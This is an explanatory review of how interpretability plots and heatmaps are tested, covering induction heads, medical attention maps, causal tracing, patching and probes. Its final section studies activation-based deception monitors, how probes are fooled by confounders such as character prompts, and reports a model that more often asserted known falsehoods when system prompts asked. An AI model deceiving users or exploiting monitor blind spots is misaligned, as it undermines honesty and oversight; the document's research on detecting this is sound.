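Induction heads are the best-known case in which an attention pattern led researchers to a real mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads are important for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to write it next.

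*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* identifies these heads by the following behaviour on repeated sequences:

- Prefix matching: the head puts its weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
- Copying: the head raises the probability of that token.

Researchers can run this test on random tokens, so neither grammar nor meaning can produce the pattern, and they know in advance which cell of the heatmap should be bright. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98 for the best head in each of eight small language models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. A pattern this unlikely to arise by chance is very strong evidence that the head finds repeated tokens.

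Evidence that the model uses these heads comes from when they appear in training and from ablation (removing a component and measuring the effect). According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Olsson and colleagues found that the heads appeared abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminated most in-context learning. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* notes that they appear at about the same time as a sudden change in the model's loss. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because many other things could change then too.

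*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing 1% of the heads, chosen for their induction scores, substantially reduced the models' ability to learn from a few examples. In a more specific intervention, the researchers left those heads in place and blocked only the induction pattern in their attention. Performance fell by about as much as when they removed the heads. This is good evidence that the bright cells in these heatmaps matter, because the researchers changed the attention shown in those cells.

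The evidence is less clear for individual heads. *Reading Without a Reader* compares removing the top induction head with removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the top head had a significantly larger effect on copying in three models. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant, although their heads also had high scores. Other heads may have compensated for the removed one. With 24 random heads for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04, so even the significant results can't be very strong by that measure.

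Copying may also be spread across many more heads than the heatmaps suggest. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that copying ability declined almost steadily as researchers removed more heads, starting with those that seemed to copy least. Nearly all the heads apparently contributed something. The attention pattern reliably identifies heads that match repeated tokens, but it doesn't show that those heads do all the copying.

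### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Heatmaps could do more harm in medicine, where a doctor might trust an answer because the right part of a scan lights up. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examined this risk in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models included the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and three versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B. The questions asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

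The researchers used three tests:

1. They compared the brightest tenth of each attention map with a box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. As controls, they shifted the box or used random boxes.
2. They measured how much of the map's total brightness fell inside a radiologist's more precise outline.
3. They covered each of 256 patches of the image in turn and recorded how much this reduced the model's preference for its answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between these reductions and the attention map.

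On 637 X-rays, the original MedGemma model's attention covered 3.7% of the correct box on average, compared with 4.2% of the shifted boxes and about 5% of the random ones. The map was therefore no better than chance at finding the relevant area. In the second test, on 643 images, no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the outline.

In the patch test, the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17 for the three main MedGemma versions and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, which the researchers tested with 64 larger patches. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect for its attention to match. Every vision-language model whose attention they examined failed at least one test.

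These attention maps show almost nothing about which patches affect the answer. The negative correlations are small, and on a second set of X-rays the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06, so the negative results aren't a reason for doctors to look at the dark areas instead. Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that spans several patches, such as the outline of an enlarged heart.

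The boxes and outlines show where a radiologist would look, so these tests can't distinguish a bad map from a model that uses the wrong part of the image. The patch test helps separate the two. For the original MedGemma model, only 15% of the measured effect came from inside the box, so even a perfect map would have been mostly outside it. But the attention map had only 9% of its brightness inside the box, so it also misrepresented the model.

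Sadanandan and Behzadan state that two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests. This control matters because it would show that a good heatmap can pass the tests. However, they report results for the classifiers only on the comparison with outlines and, for one of them, an insertion test. They don't give a patch correlation for either.

The reported gap between the classifiers and the vision-language models is also smaller than the word "passed" suggests. The brightest point of the map from one classifier, DenseNet121, fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases. The best method for the MedGemma models, which combines attention with gradients, reached 44–51%. The classifier's map used Grad-CAM, so this isn't a direct comparison of attention maps. There is strong evidence against the vision-language models' attention maps, but only weak evidence that the classifiers'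 maps are much better.

### Other vision-language models

*AnswerMap* (2026) found the same problem with everyday images when it tested attention in Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers asked the model to point to an object and checked whether the attention map was brighter where it pointed than at a random location. Even in the layer that had done best in an initial trial, the map was brighter there only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Where the model points may not show what it used to answer other questions, so the researchers also ran a deletion test.

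In that test, the researchers covered the eighth of the image that scored highest on each map. On questions about text in images, covering the area with the most attention changed 18.8% of the model's correct answers, compared with 8.2% for a random area. On more general questions, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%. Attention therefore contained some information about where the relevant text was, but no detectable information about which areas mattered for the general questions.

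Covering the area picked by the researchers' own method changed 53.4% of answers on the text questions. In this method, they show the model one strip of the image at a time and ask whether it contains the object or information in question. They have an interest in attention doing badly, but an older method that covers one square at a time also did much better than attention, at 48.8%. The large gap suggests that the images contained small areas that mattered and that the attention maps often missed them.

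Sinks may explain part of this failure. *AnswerMap* cites research showing that vision-language models put much of their attention on irrelevant parts of the image, and that only a few heads locate objects well. Averaging over many heads, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did, could hide those few. A researcher who wants to use those heads should choose them using one set of images, then cover the areas they highlight in another set and check whether the model's answers change.

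## Does a bright cell in a layer-by-position heatmap show where a computation happens?

A bright cell in a patching heatmap shows that the activation at that layer and position carries enough information to restore part of the model's answer. The model may have computed that information in an earlier layer, and other activations may carry it too. The pattern also depends on how researchers disrupted the prompt and measured the recovery. Still, a patching heatmap is usually better evidence than an attention heatmap, because each cell is the result of an experiment.

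### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is the form of patching that Meng and colleagues used on the Space Needle prompt. It compares the probability of the right answer in a clean run, a corrupted run with noise on the subject's tokens, and a restored run in which one activation gets its clean value back. The calculation uses two differences, and the second sets the colour of the cell:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

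indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

For the Space Needle prompt, the total effect is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922. Suppose restoring one activation raises the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401. The indirect effect of that activation is then 0.400, or 43% of the total. The cells' indirect effects needn't add up to the total effect, because several cells can carry the same information.

A token's activation is a running sum, so restoring it at layer 15 restores what every layer up to 15 added, and a bright cell there can't show which of those layers mattered. At the last token of the last layer, the indirect effect always equals the total effect, because the model computes its prediction from that activation alone. Meng and colleagues found bright cells near this point and rightly called them unsurprising.

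They restored the contributions of the MLPs and of attention separately to find out which mattered more at the last token of the subject. The MLPs' indirect effect peaked at 6.6 percentage points, while attention's was only 1.6.

The researchers also restored activations at that token while holding its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead had no similar effect. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than a bright cell, because it tests the route by which the restored information reaches the answer.

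Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP receives a vector for the subject and adds properties it has memorized, and that attention in later layers then copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

### Editing a fact to test its location

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP so that the vector for a subject produces a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrased prompts. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the heatmap was also bright.

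That match is an average over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knows. It measures the success of an edit by

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores, although larger effects should go with higher scores if tracing finds the best place to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

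ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

They conclude that tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model is running, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights can override it. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Tracing's poor predictions of editing success therefore don't refute Meng and colleagues' account of recall, but they weaken the support that ROME gave it, because an edit can succeed in a layer whether or not the model stores the fact there.

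Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to find which 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting these heads' activations towards those for true answers made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads seemed special.

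However, the procedure calculated each shift from the same activations as the probes, so it might have produced bad shifts for the random heads. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random heads then often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched an edit that used every head. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, editing any one of five worked as well as editing all of them, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that the model normally represents truthfulness at that location.

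### Choices that change the heatmap

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that three technical choices can change where the bright cells appear.

The heatmap depends partly on how researchers disrupt the prompt. They can add noise to "Eiffel Tower" or replace it with "Colosseum", which gives the model another ordinary prompt. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with the replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers the researchers restored together.

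Noise may exaggerate the peak by disrupting the model in ways that ordinary text never does. Zhang and Nanda looked for this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the right name, and in the clean prompt they put 58% of their attention on it. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers didn't fully repair this, though it nearly did when the researchers had swapped the names instead of adding noise. On some arithmetic tasks, however, replacing tokens produced a more concentrated pattern than noise did.

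Researchers also have to choose how to measure recovery. They can use the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last token of the subject and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Disruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
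| Replaced tokens | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one, so the claim that recall is concentrated at the subject's last token depends partly on the measure.

The third choice is how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda found that when they restored neighbouring MLPs together, the peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum of the separate effects for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

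Part of the difference can come from measuring probabilities instead of logits. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the right answer's logit is 4 lower than the wrong one's, which gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. Restoring either of two layers alone raises its logit by 2 and its probability to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 points. Restoring both raises the logit by 4 and the probability to 50%, a gain of 48 points. The logit gains add exactly, but the joint gain in probability is more than twice the sum of the separate gains.

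This can't be the whole explanation, because restoring layers together typically raised the peak by at least 20% on both measures. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone. Restoring them all may also keep corrupted information from entering between them.

Using probability as the metric can also hide harmful components. After the researchers swapped the names, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. With this metric, they missed one of two heads known to work against the right answer, but they found both with the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, using the logit difference, and restoring single layers before trying groups.

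### Backups and joint effects

Suppose a model has two components that help to produce an answer. Researchers could restore one of them in the corrupted run, or remove one from the clean run. The results depend on how the components work together:

| How the answer is produced | Restore one component | Remove one component |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | Full recovery | No loss |
| Both components are necessary | No recovery | Full loss |

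A patching heatmap has two bright cells when either of two components is enough to produce the answer, although the model could lose either one without harm. If the model needs both components, their cells are dark. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the result of patching a component doesn't limit the result of removing it, or vice versa.

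Real models have backups of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. Some backups are inactive until the main component fails. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), tests on the intact model may not distinguish such a backup from a unit that does nothing useful. Researchers can find the backup by removing the main components and then testing the others.

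The part of the effect that single tests miss is

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

If removing either component alone leaves performance unchanged but removing both lowers it by 90 percentage points, the interaction is 90 points. A heatmap made by removing one component at a time would be dark for both. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because a grid of 48 layers and 10 tokens has 480 cells but 114,960 pairs.

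Researchers who use a heatmap to choose a group of components need to test the group as a whole, because its effect may differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows such a difference in the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names.

### Patching one direction

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation. They measure how far two activations extend in that direction, then change one activation to match the other:

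patched activation = original + (other activation's value − original value) × direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can make a model use a pathway that is normally inactive. Their simplest example is a network with three internal units that returns its input unchanged. For an input of x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

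output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is always zero in normal use.

Suppose the researchers run the network on an input of 1 and patch in information from an input of 5. Patching unit 3 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 instead changes the activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, has moved unit 2 away from zero. The patch succeeds even though neither unit affects the output in a normal run.

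Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small when it chooses between two names. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that represents which name came first, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the preference for the right name.

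They repeated these tests on a direction in the running sum after layer 8, where the model was known to pass on this information. The reduction was 140.7% for the full direction, 127.5% without the disconnected part, and 123.6% for the entire activation. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. A direction that the model uses can therefore give similar results across these tests.

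Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling the MLP result an illusion. They showed that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction look wrong. In the three-unit network, patching unit 3 gives an output of 5, but removing the disconnected part reduces that output to 1.8. They also noted that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they would have treated as a failure to find anything.

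Their objection is a good reason not to rely on that test alone, but Makelov and colleagues had other evidence. Patching the entire MLP didn't have the expected effect, and they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they doubted that this happens in every MLP with such a direction. A successful patch along a direction chosen by optimization is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

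Inactive pathways may also explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. ROME can apparently make an MLP supply a new fact even if that MLP had no role in recalling the old one.

### Reading words from latent thoughts

Some layer-by-position grids show words instead of colours. Researchers make them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to words at a point where the model wouldn't normally produce a word:

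word probabilities = softmax(output weights × activation)

Each cell always has a most probable word to show, even if the activation has nothing to do with choosing a word, so a readable grid isn't surprising in itself. If "7" appears while a model is solving (3 + 4) × 5, the model may have calculated the intermediate sum, but the grid doesn't show whether later steps use it.

This method is appealing for latent reasoning models because they don't write out their intermediate steps. Earlier researchers applied it to CODI, a model trained to compress written reasoning into a series of activations called latent thoughts. They found intermediate results of arithmetic problems in these thoughts and concluded that CODI used them as a scratchpad.

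Aswal and colleagues ran the same analysis on several controls. The model without a feedback loop, which had also reproduced Coconut's search-like pattern, showed correct intermediate results more often than CODI did. A model trained only to write out its reasoning showed some of the same step-by-step pattern, so the pattern didn't depend on CODI's particular method. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the calculation much less closely at later steps, which is evidence against an orderly scratchpad. Plain GPT-2 showed almost no intermediate results, so training mattered.

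Another control helped explain the search-like pattern on graph puzzles. Coconut learns in stages, with latent thoughts gradually replacing written reasoning. Aswal and colleagues trained a version that kept the feedback loop but drew examples from other stages 30% of the time. Removing the loop hadn't altered the pattern, but this change to the training schedule reversed it, so that probability on the candidate nodes started high and was lower at deeper steps.

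The researchers deleted the latent thoughts from these models as well as from Coconut:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles without thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Model without feedback loop | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

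CODI, like Coconut, relied on its thoughts for arithmetic but not for graph puzzles. The version with mixed stages did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, which might suggest that it did not use them.

Causal tracing showed otherwise. The researchers disrupted each prompt by replacing it with another and measured recovery over all possible next words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run:

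recovery = 1 − divergence after restoring / divergence before restoring

On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together gave the best recovery for CODI and both versions of Coconut. The mixed-stage model's thoughts therefore strongly influenced its answers, even though it was more accurate without them. A bright cell can mark a harmful influence as well as a useful one. Restoring the thoughts one at a time gave much less recovery, so a heatmap of individual thoughts would have understated their joint effect.

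Restoring Coconut's thoughts recovered almost nothing on graph puzzles. Aswal and colleagues could still change its answers to these puzzles by amplifying, by up to 100 times, the directions in the thoughts that its prediction error was most sensitive to. This worked significantly better than amplifying random directions. The thoughts can therefore affect the answers, but such large amplification may push the model far outside its normal operation.

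The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with a separate model trained for each task, so some of the contrast between graph puzzles and arithmetic may come from the training rather than the tasks.

### One neuron, several concepts

Researchers often interpret a single neuron by looking at the text that activates it most. They may shade each token by the neuron's activation or list the top sentences. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used such lists in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and found that a neuron's apparent meaning depended on which dataset the sentences came from.

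Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, for example, was most active on questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from the website Quora. When the text came from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences included descriptions of characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear but probably wrong label for the neuron.

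To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Two people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine many neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns are real, but they are not evidence that single neurons are BERT's basic units of meaning. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

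Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so those at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and the sentences at the far end of a direction differ from one dataset to another.

Some directions did keep part of their meaning. For 27.0% of the neuron–word pairs tested in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In 5.9% of pairs, the trend went the same way in both datasets, about twice the 3.1% expected if the trends were unrelated.

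Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Shaded text needs the same check because it also shows only how a neuron responds to the passages the researcher chose. Without that check, someone might use neuron 221 to detect questions about songs and get false alarms from Wikipedia sentences that begin with a date.

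## Which tests should accompany a plot used for a safety claim?

A plot used to support a safety claim needs at least a test on new data from different situations and a comparison with null models that went through the same analysis. A claim about how the model works also needs an intervention.

A plot of a language model's activations, with one dot per response, might show honest and deceptive responses in two separate groups. A developer might present it as evidence that a monitor could detect deception from activations. Such a monitor would be useful. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often going along with system prompts (standing instructions that set up a conversation) that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

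### Two groups from random numbers

The two groups can appear even if the activations contain no information about deception. For example, we can draw 50 random vectors for each class, each with 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates. If we subtract one class's average from the other's and project all 100 vectors onto the resulting direction, the two classes form separate groups.

By chance, the two averages differ by about √(2/50) = 0.2 in each coordinate. The projection lines up all 4,096 of these small differences so that they add up instead of cancelling. With d coordinates and n vectors per class, the distance between the groups is

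gap ≈ √(2d/n) = √(2 × 4,096 / 50) ≈ 12.8

Each group has a standard deviation of about 1 along this direction, so the plot shows two tight groups with a wide empty band between them. The gap disappears if someone draws another 50 vectors per class and projects them onto the same direction, because the averages then typically differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the false gap smaller. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 directions, the gap would be 2 standard deviations. Using more examples also shrinks the gap, and 5,000 vectors per class would reduce it from 12.8 to about 1.3.

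A real difference between the classes would hardly change the plot. If the classes were 3 standard deviations apart, the gap in the plot would be √(3² + 12.8²), or about 13.1, compared with 12.8 if there were no real difference. On new data the gap would be only about 0.7, because the direction would still mostly reflect chance differences. A weak result on new data can therefore mean that the researchers had too few examples.

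Ordinary PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't select a direction for how well it separates the classes. On the same random vectors, the first principal component would separate the classes by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the best of all 99 components by only about half a standard deviation. Two distinct groups in a PCA plot are therefore much better evidence of a real difference than two groups in a plot whose axes were chosen using the labels. A reader needs to know which kind of plot it is.

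But the plot may separate the responses by something other than deception, such as their length, topic or system prompt. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded activations from the language model Gemma 3 4B as it judged whether 85 statements were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At layer 12, the first principal component explained 92.2% of the variance, but it reflected almost nothing except the length of the activation vectors, with which it had a correlation of 0.99995. When Lee rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

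### Measuring the gap in the original space

Researchers should first check the separation without a projection. The distance between the class averages isn't enough, because it would also be 12.8 for the random vectors. A better measure splits the data in half and calculates the difference between the deceptive and honest averages separately in each half. If these differences are D₁ and D₂, then

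cross-validated squared distance = D₁ · D₂

Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so this product averages zero when the classes are the same and 25 when they are truly 5 standard deviations apart. For the random vectors, with 25 per class in each half, chance alone would typically give a value between −5 and 5. Projection-quality scores can't replace this measurement, because they would be just as high for a meaningless gap.

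### New data and new situations

A test on held-out data exposes a gap caused by noise, as long as researchers fix the direction and layer beforehand. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower AUROC means the detector tends to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. When researchers split the data, they have to keep related examples together, as Lee did with each statement, its rewordings and its coherent counterpart.

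Held-out data from the same source usually contain the same confounders, so researchers also need to test on data from other sources. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even when the speaker didn't express it. On held-out dialogues, the probe's accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most contained little discernible emotion, and the researchers concluded that it may have overfitted to quirks of the training dialogues.

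Deception probes have passed some demanding tests of this kind. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on spontaneous deception, for example about insider trading, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

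In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found serious weaknesses in earlier lie-detection probes. They collected true answers from models acting as ordinary assistants and false answers from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight types of probe they set out to test had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a system prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character prompt. When the researchers placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt, the AUROC of one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of another fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

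In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". Every earlier probe scored below chance except one that had ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests. This is strong evidence that the probes don't separate truth from obedience. The test doesn't show how often they would miss deception in practice, because role-play isn't always deception and a model playing a flat-earther would rarely give the true answer.

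Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on examples in which truth and obedience conflict. It scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confounders but only 0.171 with the shared prompts, so there are probably other confounders that these tests don't cover.

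### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well because it has memorized its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of an early language model, ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing individual words and memorizing the label for each. They then calculated

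selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the neural network was much better at memorizing, so its real-task score is weaker evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

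Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. A heatmap of accuracy alone would have highlighted ELMo's first layer, where the linear probe reached 97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so memorizing each word's label is the best possible strategy in that task. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about memorization, but a selectivity score has no precise meaning by itself.

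For deception, high selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but a probe that reads the system prompt could also be highly selective. A control for the suspected confounder is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC. For deception, researchers could shuffle the labels within each topic or system prompt.

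### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT. The researchers ran BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. They then made a grid of layers and principal components, and coloured each cell where the correlation with positive or negative sentiment had a p-value below 0.05. Several cells were coloured, although the network had learned nothing. In a grid of 12 layers and 20 components, chance alone would colour about 12 of the 240 cells.

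Correcting for the number of cells should remove these weak correlations, but a harder problem remains. A probe on a random network can do much better than guessing, because the network passes on information about the words it receives. The paper therefore proposes a randomization test:

1. Run the whole analysis on the trained model and record its score.
2. Randomize the model's weights, repeat the whole analysis and record the new score.
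3. Repeat step 2 until there are B random networks.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The researchers applied the test to sentiment in 1,000 sentences, using 100 random networks. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words.

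A different null model keeps a trained model's word vectors and randomizes all the later layers. In the language model Pythia-160M, a linear probe can partly predict latitude and longitude from the vectors for place names, with an R² of about 0.45. With the later layers randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added geographical structure beyond what the word vectors contained.

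If a random network separates deceptive responses from honest ones as well as the trained model does, the wording probably reveals the deception, and a simple text filter might work as well as a monitor that reads activations. Such a monitor is most valuable when the text shows no sign of deception.

Shuffling the honest and deceptive labels tests a different explanation, that the analysis would find a gap between any two groups. Researchers have to recalculate the direction after every shuffle. In the example with random vectors, each shuffle would again produce a gap of about 12.8, so the original gap wouldn't stand out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but that is a poor null model for most linear probes, because training would find the rotated direction and reach about the same accuracy.

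Another useful test is whether the analysis can detect a real effect. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) used artificial data with a known answer to test a measure of how language models represent words. When the true effect was zero, the method reported an effect in 5% of 6,300 runs. When the effect made up 3% of the representation, the method detected it in all 900 runs. If the method had missed that effect, a null result from it would be almost no evidence that an effect was absent.

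### How many layers and plots?

Testing many layers creates the same problem as choosing the best of fifteen plots. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Lee did this after finding that a probe distinguished coherent statements best at layer 18. The probe did better there with the real labels than with any of the 1,999 shuffled sets, which gives p = 1/2,000 = 0.0005. Multiplying by the 35 depths tested gives 0.0175.

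The number of null runs limits this approach, because with B runs the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks it is 0.048, which is low enough for one planned test but not for 40. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 40 layers would take at least 799 null runs. Twenty are enough if researchers instead compare the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each null run, as in the permutation test for similarity heatmaps.

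### Other seeds and other prompts

Repeating the analysis with several random seeds shows whether a result depends on one split of the data or one training run. For deception, researchers should also vary the prompts from which they derive the direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes performed. A plot based on one pair of prompts may show an unusually good or bad case, so the range of results across several pairs would be more informative.

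### An intervention with a predicted effect

If the model uses the direction in the plot to decide whether to deceive, moving activations along it should change how often the model deceives. Researchers should predict the sign and rough size of the change in advance. They should also try random vectors of the same length and check that the model still answers ordinary questions well.

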